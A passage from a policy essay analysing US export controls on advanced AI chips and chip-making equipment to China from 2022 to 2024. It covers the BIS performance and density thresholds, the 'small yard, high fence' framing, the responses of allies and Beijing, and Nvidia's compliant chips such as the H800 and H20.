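|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 600 | 1 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 900 | 1.5 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 1,800 | 3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 29 | 3,600 | 6 |

The scores come from Nvidia's published speeds. For Rubin, that is 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, its figure for training.

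In 2022, a chip just under the limit could do about 96% as many calculations as an A100 and a little under a third as many as an H100. This was not especially strict by the old standard, since the limit was only about one Nvidia generation behind the newest product. Four years later, the same chip could do less than 4% as many calculations as a Rubin chip. A sliding scale that released each chip once it was two generations old would by then have let China buy the H100, and Rubin would have been about nine times as powerful as the best chip allowed, instead of 29 times. Sullivan was referring to manufacturing generations rather than Nvidia's product generations, but a fixed limit has the same effect on both.

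These ratios overstate what the 2022 rule did by itself. A company could sell China a chip with any amount of processing power, provided the chip's link stayed below 600 gigabytes a second. A seller would therefore slow only the link, so the rule enforced just the smaller gap in the last column. A slow link hampers a large training run, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but it matters much less for smaller jobs.

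The comparison is also between single chips. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity, and China can make its own chips. Officials have since changed the test and, for some chips, the licensing policy, so the table shows what the October 2022 limits would have done if the government had not changed them.

### Supercomputers and the 28 listed organisations

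BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100,000 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the space taken up by 400 equipment racks, or a room 80 feet square. About 5,100 A100 chips would meet the 64-bit threshold, based on the chip's top 64-bit speed of 19.5 trillion operations a second.

An exporter who knows that goods are going into such a machine in China needs a licence even for many ordinary chips well below the limits for AI chips. Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the definition as a catch-all for computing power, however the builder achieves it, and warns that operators of ordinary data centres might have to check whether their facilities meet it. But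 the requirement applies only if the seller knows how the goods will be used. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking, but a buyer who hides the purpose well enough can still get the chips. BIS expected this control to bring in only five more licence applications a year.

The United States had already tried to stop sales to particular supercomputer builders. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling its Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which it believed was using supercomputers for work on nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, the university then bought the latest Xeons through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them.

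The October rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the university. Seven are national supercomputing centres. Others include processor designers such as Phytium and Hygon, and companies known for surveillance technology, such as SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua. Until then, their listing had mainly covered American-origin goods. BIS used a new version of the foreign direct product rule to extend the restrictions to foreign-made goods, because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States.

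A Taiwanese foundry needs a licence to make almost any chip for these 28, whatever the chip's performance, while other Chinese companies can still order chips below the limits. CSIS was surprised that BIS had left out Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips whose customers included suppliers of military supercomputers. Cambricon could therefore still have chips below the limits made abroad.

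The October rule also created two versions of the foreign direct product rule that apply to China as a whole, one for advanced chips and one for goods going into supercomputers. BIS extended the chip version to designs that Chinese companies send to foreign foundries, citing earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese firms had ended up supporting China's military.

### Machines and the people who service them

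BIS first restricted a short list of chip-making equipment under a new code, 3B090. The code covers machines that deposit very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and exporters need a licence to send one to any fab in China. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) explains that the list includes only American machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time, mostly from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Martijn Rasser was then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Kevin Wolf is a trade lawyer.

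A much broader control goes by what the fab produces. It applies to any fab in China that makes at least one of these:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- NAND chips, which store data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells;
- DRAM chips, which hold the data a processor is working on, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. (The half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip.)

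An exporter who knows that goods will help such a fab develop or produce chips needs a licence for any item covered by US export regulations. Exporters who do not know what a fab makes still need a licence to send it specialised chip-making equipment, materials, software or know-how. This is stricter than the rule for supercomputers, under which a seller who genuinely does not know how the goods will be used may be able to ship them without a licence.

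SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. CSIS points out that the SMIC plant concerned would lose even older American equipment, and concludes that Washington wanted to shut down the production line, along with the most advanced plants of the memory maker YMTC. This went further than any version of the sliding scale, which had restricted machines according to how advanced they were. Now even the most ordinary machine could be barred if the fab was too advanced.

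BIS also required licences for goods that would help anyone in China develop or make chip-making equipment, however old the technology. The rule was meant to keep American parts from Chinese toolmakers but, as Rasser and Wolf noted, it did not stop them from buying foreign-made parts from suppliers outside the United States.

The last of the four restrictions applies to "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They need a licence to ship goods to these advanced fabs, help someone else ship them, or service equipment there, even if the goods are entirely foreign and outside US export regulations. The law lets BIS control what Americans do to support nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. Such controls usually apply only to people who know what they are supporting. BIS argued that China's policy of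 merging civilian and military industry makes this hard to know, and gave public notice that work for any advanced Chinese fab could amount to such support. An American therefore needs a licence even to repair a Dutch machine in an advanced fab that makes memory for phones.

Rasser and Wolf call this provision a "quiet masterstroke" because it affected production lines that were already running. The machines need constant attention, and many of the engineers and executives behind China's progress were US persons. ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura took their American staff off such work almost immediately.

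Most applications for these licences face a presumption of denial. As an exception, BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip-making goods are going to fabs in China whose owners come from the United States or certain friendly countries. It considers the level of technology, the customers and the owner's plans for complying with the rule. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon received one-year licences for their Chinese plants. The exception does not cover finished AI chips, and CSIS observes that even an American company could no longer send them to its own data centre in China.

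Companies based outside China could keep assembling and testing advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere until 7 April 2023. Gibson Dunn doubted that six months was long enough to move the work, since factories in other countries might already be full.

### Weapons, surveillance or a lead?

To justify the rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve radar and electronic warfare, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also accused China of using AI to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS did not give Sullivan's goal of keeping the largest possible lead as a reason. The law would have allowed it to cite American technological leadership, because Congress had listed that among the purposes of export controls.

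The military argument supports a fixed limit at least as well as Sullivan's does. A chip that can help simulate a nuclear explosion in 2022 can still do so in 2032, even if newer chips are on sale by then. If BIS cared only about weapons, it would have a good reason never to raise the limit, and the widening gap would be a side effect. So the fixed limit alone doesn't show which purpose officials had in mind.

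The argument is less convincing as a reason for such a broad ban. Chhabra himself thinks weapons laboratories need so few chips that export controls can hardly stop them. To justify refusing every buyer in China, BIS also had to argue that military-civil fusion makes any buyer a possible supplier to the army. The Intel case is good evidence that restricting only named military buyers doesn't work, but weaker evidence that a nationwide ban will, because a laboratory that can buy a few thousand chips through shell companies in China may also be able to buy them through shell companies abroad.

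The surveillance argument fits the list of 28 organisations, several of which make surveillance systems, better than it fits the chip limits. A company can run face recognition on camera footage with modest chips that exchange little data, and those chips stayed legal for most buyers. The limits would mainly affect the training of large new surveillance models.

The limits on flash memory are the hardest part of the controls to explain as a weapons measure. Apple had recently been considering buying flash memory from YMTC for iPhones sold in China. BIS argued that advanced memory helps with military work because it stores more data and makes computing more efficient, but much the same argument could apply to almost any improved component. Sullivan's speech offers a simpler explanation. He had named "advanced logic and memory chips" as technologies in which the United States needed as large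 a lead as possible, and the fab limits cover both.

BIS comes closest to Sullivan's position where it writes that China's ability to make such chips at home "would be contrary to U.S. national security". Rasser and Wolf state more plainly that the capability is a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". On this view, the two aims nearly coincide, because hindering any advanced Chinese fab also hinders the army. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the result as effectively ending the distinction between civilian and military uses in these sectors. But if the controls must be tied to a particular weapon, the stated grounds justify much less than BIS imposed.

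Rasser and Wolf noted that Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres abroad, unless the provider knew that it was for weapons of mass destruction. This omission is evidence against the view that the administration sought the largest possible lead in AI, since a government with that aim would want to prevent such renting. A government worried mainly about nuclear simulations might allow it, because an army is unlikely to run them on a foreign company's machines. But BIS may have left the gap because it lacked a clear legal power over rented computing.

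BIS had at least two practical reasons to write about weapons. Its power to restrict US persons came from the law on weapons support, so that part of the rule had to be connected to weapons. The United States also had to persuade its allies. The Dutch government was willing to stop exports for military use, but according to Rasser and Wolf, it considered machines that made mostly commercial chips too indirect a threat. The goal of keeping America as far ahead as possible would hardly have persuaded the Dutch more.

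### Acting alone and at once

After more than twenty months of talks, American officials still had no agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on equipment controls. They could not use the usual international route, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it needs the consent of every member, including Russia (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 7 October, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, describes allies as "briefed and consulted", but they had not agreed to impose the same controls.

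BIS issued the rule without first publishing a draft for public comment. One procedure for controlling new technologies would have required that step, but BIS declined to use it because it considered the matter urgent. The equipment controls took effect on the day of the announcement, those on US persons five days later, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Companies could comment afterwards, until December.

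Rasser and Wolf defended the timing, partly because the H100 was about to go on sale. They also thought the United States could make a stronger case to its allies after restricting its own toolmakers, because it would then have "skin in the game".

Rasser and Wolf considered the argument for waiting. The compute behind the largest AI models was doubling about every ten months, so China might depend even more on American chips in a few years, and a threat to cut off the supply would then be more powerful. They answered that nobody could predict this well, because the cost of compute gave researchers a strong reason to find methods that needed less of it. So far, though, demand for compute has kept growing. OpenAI's compute, for example, grew many times over between 2023 and 2025.

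That doesn't show that waiting would have been wise. A growing need for compute would also have made the chips China bought while the US waited more important. CSIS reports that Chinese companies expected wider controls on equipment and were already buying far more of it than they needed. Longer talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments would have given them more time to stockpile, which seems a better reason for acting quickly than any forecast about AI methods.

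The main objection to acting alone is the long-standing concern about foreign availability. Bown, an economist, argued that if Dutch and Japanese toolmakers replaced American ones, the controls would hurt American companies without protecting anyone. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS gave a similar warning in War on the Rocks (2023), adding that American choke points would weaken over time. *The Illusion of Controls* uses the chip industry to argue more generally that countries cannot easily use their place in a supply chain as a weapon.

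Bown also doubted that the United States could solve the problem by extending its own law to foreign companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by supplying equipment that let the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. By one estimate, the United States would have to spend $8 billion on new ways to track the submarines, but a Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000. Congress responded in 1988 with heavy penalties for future violations by foreign companies. Bown argued that such penalties give an ally a reason to oppose adding products to CoCom's list. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could see whether allies would do so, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that American attempts to enforce CoCom's controls on allies caused political crises.

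These objections are much stronger against the controls on chip-making equipment than against those on finished chips. The best AI chips were all American designs, and every foundry that could make rival chips used some American equipment, so BIS could stop sales of finished chips without waiting for another government. But Rasser and Wolf themselves estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could produce substitutes for the restricted American tools within months, which might reach Chinese fabs as early as 2023. On equipment, they and Bown agreed that the controls would fail without the allies, and disagreed only about whether the United States should have gone first.

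By December 2022, the press was reporting that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed in principle to adopt controls, which they did the following year. Almost two years of talks had failed before the US rule, so an agreement this soon after it suggests that going first helped, or at least did less harm than Bown feared. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, called the agreement a political success, but noted that neither country ever matched the US ban on its citizens working in advanced Chinese fabs. When ASML withdrew its American staff in October 2022, their Dutch colleagues could legally continue the same work.

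## "Small yard, high fence": the promised limits and the answers of allies and Beijing

Five days after the October rule came out, Sullivan described the approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that the government would strictly control a few technologies and leave other trade with China open. This reassured allies, some of whom later adopted their own controls. Chinese officials never accepted this description and called the policy containment.

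### Where the phrase came from

Robert Gates, President Obama's defense secretary, used a similar image in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (April 2010). He wanted a system with "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items", mainly because he thought the United States controlled too much. Officials were approving well over 95% of applications to export to European Union and NATO countries. He recalled that his staff at the CIA in the 1980s had wasted time tracking technologies "you could buy at Radio Shack". He wanted officials to concentrate on the "crown jewels", especially those that no foreign company or government could duplicate. A technology would move to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive. Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* uses the usual short version of the idea, "higher fences around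 fewer items".

Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two China specialists at American think tanks, used the phrase "small yard, high fence" in late 2018 and credited it to Gates, though his 2010 speech expressed the idea in different words. Their essay, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, republished by Al Majalla, opposed the first Trump administration's moves to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. They wanted the government to choose carefully what to protect, then protect it aggressively. They also warned that limiting chip companies' sales to China would make them less able to innovate, because Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel put much of their Chinese profit into research.

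The phrase "small yard, high fence" came from people who wanted fewer or more precise controls. Gates's version also allowed for lifting controls on technologies as they aged, which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had just abandoned.

### What Sullivan promised

Sullivan adopted the formula at Georgetown University on 12 October 2022. He said that think tanks had discussed the concept for years and added, "We are now implementing it" (White House, 2022). He gave military and surveillance reasons for the new controls, as BIS had. But he also said that choke points for foundational technologies "have to be inside that yard". By that standard, an item can be restricted because it is hard to replace and so gives the United States leverage, whether or not it is especially dangerous.

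Sullivan made the promise most fully in April 2023, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). He said the controls would cover "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily", and would stay focused on technology that could "tilt the military balance". They would not cut off trade, he said, and he pointed out that trade with China had set a record the year before. The administration called this approach "de-risking", as opposed to decoupling, or separating the two economies.

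In October 2024 Sullivan explained how officials decided what belonged in the yard. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed four questions:

- Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
- Where is the United States ahead, with competitors trying hardest to catch up, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
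- Could competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in a third country?
- How broad a coalition could the United States build around the control, and keep together?

The last two questions concern the old problem of foreign availability, and officials who took them seriously would reject many possible controls. But none of the four covers how far behind a rival should be or when a control should end. Sullivan had also become a little more guarded about the size of the yard, saying that it was small and that "we're not looking to expand it needlessly".

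### A small yard and the largest possible lead

"Small yard, high fence" limits how many technologies the government controls, while the goal Sullivan announced in September 2022 concerns the size of the US lead over China in each of them. A government can in principle do both by choosing only a few technologies and seeking the largest possible lead in those.

In practice, seeking the largest possible lead makes it harder to keep the yard small. A government that starts by controlling only AI chips has a reason to control the machines that make them, then the parts for those machines, then the memory that goes beside the chips. It also has a reason to control slightly slower chips, and sales to countries from which smugglers might send chips on to China. A government that wanted only a two-generation lead could stop adding controls once it had secured that lead.

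Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS made a related criticism in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (The New York Times, 2024). He thought the administration was falling short on two goals that were "inherently in conflict": fundamentally shifting the competition over technology and leaving the world economy undisturbed. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, is harsher. His *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* argues that the yard could not stay small once officials had described chips, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as major security concerns.

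Chips also make "small" hard to define. In his April 2023 speech, Sullivan called semiconductors essential both to consumer goods and to future technologies from AI to synthetic biology. Controls on only a few dozen products can therefore affect a large part of an economy.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

When the October rule appeared, there were good reasons to doubt that allies would follow. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, pointed out that commercial pressure had forced Washington to shorten CoCom's lists even during the Cold War. America's allies trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union, and many of them see China as less of a threat.

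The Dutch and Japanese governments nevertheless reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that controls were coming, with three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She was more open about leadership than BIS had been, though she meant the Netherlands' own. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rule named China. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV lithography, and for some deposition tools. Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment on 31 March, and they took effect on 23 July.

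When Sullivan said in April that key allies had "followed suit", neither rule was yet in force. Chinese fabs used the delay to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, though partly because ASML was filling a backlog of orders.

The Dutch and Japanese rules also covered only listed machines, whereas the American rules set broader limits on goods and services for advanced fabs. A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore still sell such a fab an unlisted machine, or repair one it already had, when an American competitor could not. The Dutch list omitted ASML's older immersion models, which can also make chips below 14 nanometres if the fab prints each layer several times. The United States extended its own law to some sales of those models in October 2023, and the Dutch government took over the licensing a year later.

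The omissions mattered because a fab needs hundreds of machines and keeps them for many years. Stopping new sales of the best models slows its expansion, but a fab with plenty of older machines, and people to service them, can keep improving. American toolmakers could still lose business to allied companies, as Bown had feared.

In October 2024, Sullivan was asked how he had persuaded allies to accept the most aggressive controls. He described "an intense give and take" within and between governments, according to the Brookings Institution transcript, and believed the allies broadly agreed on the method, if not on every application. This is probably fair, since the Dutch and Japanese accepted that some chip-making equipment was a security matter. The narrow formula made that easier, but they did not agree to hold China as far back as possible.

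### Containment, and the administration's reply

Chinese officials objected to the purpose of the controls as well as their scope. At his summit with Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023, President Xi Jinping said that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development" and to deprive its people of their right to development, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the ministry's other account of the meeting, he borrowed an American term to say that attempts to suppress China were "creating risks instead of 'de-risking'". When the two met in Lima a year later, Xi told Biden publicly that a small yard with high fences "is not what a major country should pursue" (*Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping*, 2024). In private, according to the ministry, he added that the United States should not "overstretch"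 the concept of national security.

China also made its development one of four "red lines" for Washington, alongside Taiwan, human rights and China's political system. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* suggests Xi may have been setting ground rules for the incoming Trump administration.

China also argued that the controls would fail. CGTN's *China says no containment can hold back its development* (2023) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in May 2023 that containment would only strengthen China's resolve to become self-reliant. This is compatible with the charge of containment, since a policy can aim at containment and fail. But if the controls did China so little harm, it is harder to see how they would threaten its right to development.

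The administration replied that its measures were limited and it was being open about them. Sullivan told the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2024 that they were "not about holding anybody back". He said American officials had explained the controls to their Chinese counterparts in advance and told them the aim was not to undermine China's prosperity. Stephen Hadley, who had held Sullivan's job under President George W. Bush, asked him whether the United States shouldn't admit that some of the measures would hurt the Chinese economy anyway. In the Council's transcript, *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, Sullivan does not deny this, but answers that China had long taken measures in the name of security that hurt American workers and companies.

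That is a reasonable point about fairness, but it doesn't establish the policy's purpose. Sixteen months earlier, Sullivan had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain chips, and a country that withholds chips for that purpose means to hold somebody back. His better defence is that the aim applied to a few technologies, not to China's growth as a whole. Most chips and nearly everything else stayed on sale. A right to development also doesn't obviously include a right to buy another country's most advanced technology. Still, Sullivan had called these technologies the foundation of future prosperity, so Chinese leaders had some reason to think that losing access to them would harm more than a few weapons programmes.

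### China's countermeasures

China's early responses were modest. On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its controls, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of Micron, the American memory chip maker. On 21 May it announced that Micron's products had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. This did China little harm because Samsung and SK Hynix made similar chips.

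Minerals gave Beijing more leverage, because China was the dominant producer of gallium, used in radar and other high-frequency chips, and germanium, used in infrared optics and fibre-optic cable. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that exporters of both would need licences from 1 August. In October, three days after that month's American rule, it announced that types of graphite used in batteries would need licences from December. It added antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024.

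These rules applied worldwide, and exporters could still get licences. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington's last large package of chip controls, China went further and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also promised to punish companies in other countries that passed the minerals on. Triolo calls the Chinese system a mirror image of the American one, with its own controls on end uses and rules that apply in third countries.

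Sullivan called the first mineral controls self-defeating (Fortune, *China export controls on chip metals self-defeating, says Jake Sullivan*, 2023). The usual reasoning is that customers who fear losing a supply will look for another. Mao had said much the same about American chips two months before. Whether controls defeat themselves in this way depends on how long replacement takes, and in 2023 the American position looked stronger on that point. Other countries had refined gallium before and could do so again at a price, but ASML was still the only company making EUV machines for commercial production. However, China could restrict far more than two metals, and Triolo reports that the United States will need years to find other sources of some rare earths.

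### Does seeking the largest lead make both sides less safe?

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one country's precautions make another feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up worse off. This can happen even if neither intends to attack, because each can see the other's actions more clearly than the reasons for them.

The largest-lead policy seems likely to cause this problem. If the United States had said it needed to stay two generations ahead, Chinese leaders could at least have known what would satisfy it. "As large of a lead as possible" sets no such limit, so Chinese restraint would not obviously bring relief, and each Chinese advance would give Washington a reason to tighten the controls. Triolo adds that controls which appear to target economic growth help the hardliners in Beijing who want to decouple.

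In a 2019 article, Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who later served with him in the Biden administration, warned that failing to connect competitive means to clear ends could lead to competition for its own sake and then to a dangerous cycle of confrontation. Michael Froman, the council's president, reminded Sullivan of the warning when introducing him in January 2024.

There are two good objections. China's campaign for self-sufficiency in chips is much older than the speech, so American controls can at most have intensified it. The dilemma also assumes that both countries mainly want to be safe, whereas the administration believed that China also wanted to reshape the international order and was building up its forces to do so. If so, American restraint might have helped China's army without reassuring anyone. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese measures several times followed American or allied ones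 within days. That timing fits a cycle of precautions, but it also fits retaliation meant to gain bargaining power.

The administration tried to contain the danger through talks, and at Woodside Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on the risks of AI. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) describes the agreement as one of the welcome results of a summit from which many people had expected little. Sullivan and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, worked out the details in Bangkok in January 2024. Sullivan expected the talks to focus on managing risk because the two governments had such different ideas about governing AI.

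The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, who had helped design the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

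The only substantive agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States Institute of Peace listed this among the meeting's notable outcomes. The United States had already made that commitment for its own forces in 2022, but China's commitment was new. The statement is short and has no means of verification. Still, it addresses a real danger, that a government afraid of being too slow might hand a launch decision to a machine, and it shows that two rivals can agree on this while one withholds chips from the other. It did not address the fear of falling behind, which the chip controls had given China more reason to feel.

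### Did the yard stay small?

The administration kept adding to its controls until its last week. The table also includes limits on American investment because Sullivan counted these as part of protecting technology.

| Date | What the administration added |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips, supercomputer parts, and equipment and services for advanced fabs |
| December 2022 | YMTC, Cambricon and more than 30 other organisations, on the Entity List |
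| August 2023 | An order restricting American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, in force from January 2025 |
| October 2023 | More AI chips, more machines and more destinations |
| September 2024 | Quantum computers, tools and know-how for the newest transistors, and some metal 3D printers |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more machines and 140 more organisations |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, controls on some AI models, and some biotechnology laboratory equipment |

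Most of these additions concern chips and AI, so Sullivan could fairly say the subject had stayed narrow. Triolo overstates the growth by including whole supply chains for wind turbines, electric cars and batteries. The administration put tariffs on Chinese electric cars and batteries and moved to ban Chinese software in cars, but these measures restricted Chinese goods entering the United States rather than American technology going to China.

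Within chips and AI, though, the yard grew a great deal to include slower chips, more kinds of chipmaking equipment, memory, and buyers in most of the world. Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022. He also points out that some of the original limits covered technology behind the frontier. The fab controls began at 16 nanometres in October 2022, when leading companies were already making chips at 7 and 5.

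Sullivan had told the Council on Foreign Relations to expect regular updates, because the controls had to evolve with the technology even though the standards behind them stayed the same. Gates had expected older items to need less control as technology changed. Between October 2022 and January 2025, however, almost all the updates tightened the controls, and BIS did not lift them for any major class of AI chip or chip-making machine sold to China.

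## Closing the gaps: the rules of October 2023 and December 2024

Several of the later controls responded to companies that had found ways around the earlier ones. Nvidia was the first. It made the A800 and H800 comply with the October 2022 rule by slowing their links to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The A800 was otherwise the same as the A100. The H800 was nearly the same as the H100, though Nvidia also cut its speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and AI models hardly ever use. Nvidia could legally sell both chips to almost anyone in China.

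### Why the slower chips were nearly as good

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as it wrote in its revised chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS cited public reporting, companies' comments and intelligence, but published no measurements.

A rough calculation shows why it was probably right. Developers usually put eight of these chips in a server, and the fast links connect those eight. Data going from one server to another travels over a separate, much slower network, which is the same for both chips. The cut therefore affects only what the chips exchange inside each server. Suppose an H100 spends 90% of a training step calculating and 10% waiting for data from its neighbours. On an H800 the waiting takes 900/400 = 2.25 times as long, so the whole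 step takes

0.90 + 0.10 × 2.25 = 1.125

times as long, and the buyer loses about a ninth of the chip's training speed. A chip with full-speed links but only a third of the processing speed would take 2.8 times as long. Good engineers can lose even less than a ninth by having the chips calculate while data is on its way. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

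### Total performance and density

The revised rule, which BIS announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the test of link speed. It kept the processing limit of 4,800 and defined the score more exactly, because companies had complained that nobody knew what counted as an "operation". The definition is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length).

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The exporter must use the chip's highest theoretical speed, choose whichever bit length gives the highest score, and add up the scores of all the processors on the chip. For most chips the result is the same as under the old formula.

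BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, generally those made at 16 nanometres or below, and leaves out separate memory stacks.

BIS worried that buyers would replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.4. If total performance were the only test, Nvidia could sell a quarter-size version with a TPP of about 3,960, and four of these would match an H100 while using the same total amount of silicon. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, thinks officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 but realised this would also catch discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates a small new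 chip from a large old one, because newer manufacturing fits more computing into each square millimetre.

For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures work together as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
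| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS |
| Anything lower | | Nothing under this code |

An exporter who notifies BIS must wait up to 25 days while officials decide whether the sale needs a licence. CSET calls this an expedited licence and points out that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply.

Chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, such as gaming chips, need only a notification, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. This applied to Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia soon released a version for China that was about a tenth slower, with a TPP below 4,800.

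### The A800, the H800 and the H20

Nvidia's specifications give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimetres) | Density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Status for China after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence or notification |

Administration officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Both chips exceed it, but they also exceed the old limit of 4,800, so dropping the link test was enough to stop them. The density limit of 5.92 is 2% below the A100's density. BIS had set the 2022 limits just below that chip's specifications, and it seems to have based the density limit on the A100 too.

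The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to immediately stop unlicensed sales of its affected data-centre chips. Within weeks, the press had reported details of the H20.

The H20 was almost the fastest single-die chip Nvidia could sell in China without notifying BIS. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the notification threshold of 2,400. Below that threshold, a chip also had to keep its density under 3.2 to avoid notification, so a chip that scored almost 2,400 needed at least 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres of silicon, nearly as much as a factory can print in one piece. The H20 is large enough because it uses the same die as the H100, with most of the processing capacity switched off.

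The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023) had described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The threshold did not prevent the next workaround, the H20, but did make it much less useful for training. The H800 had matched the H100's processing speed at most bit lengths. The H20 had 15% of that speed, so matching one H100 took almost seven H20s, even though each H20 die cost Nvidia about as much to make.

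But BIS had set no limit on memory and no longer limited links, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed and more and faster memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that it can read at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second for the standard H100.

This matters because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. A model of 70 billion numbers at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that model about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so for a single user the H20 generates text about a fifth faster, even though it is far slower at arithmetic.

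That advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because one pass through memory can produce a token for each of them. In this simplified example, the H20's processors become the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at about 300. The H20 is also slow at reading long prompts, because that takes a lot of arithmetic. It was therefore good for some of the work of running models but poor for training them.

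### Other countries and foreign subsidiaries

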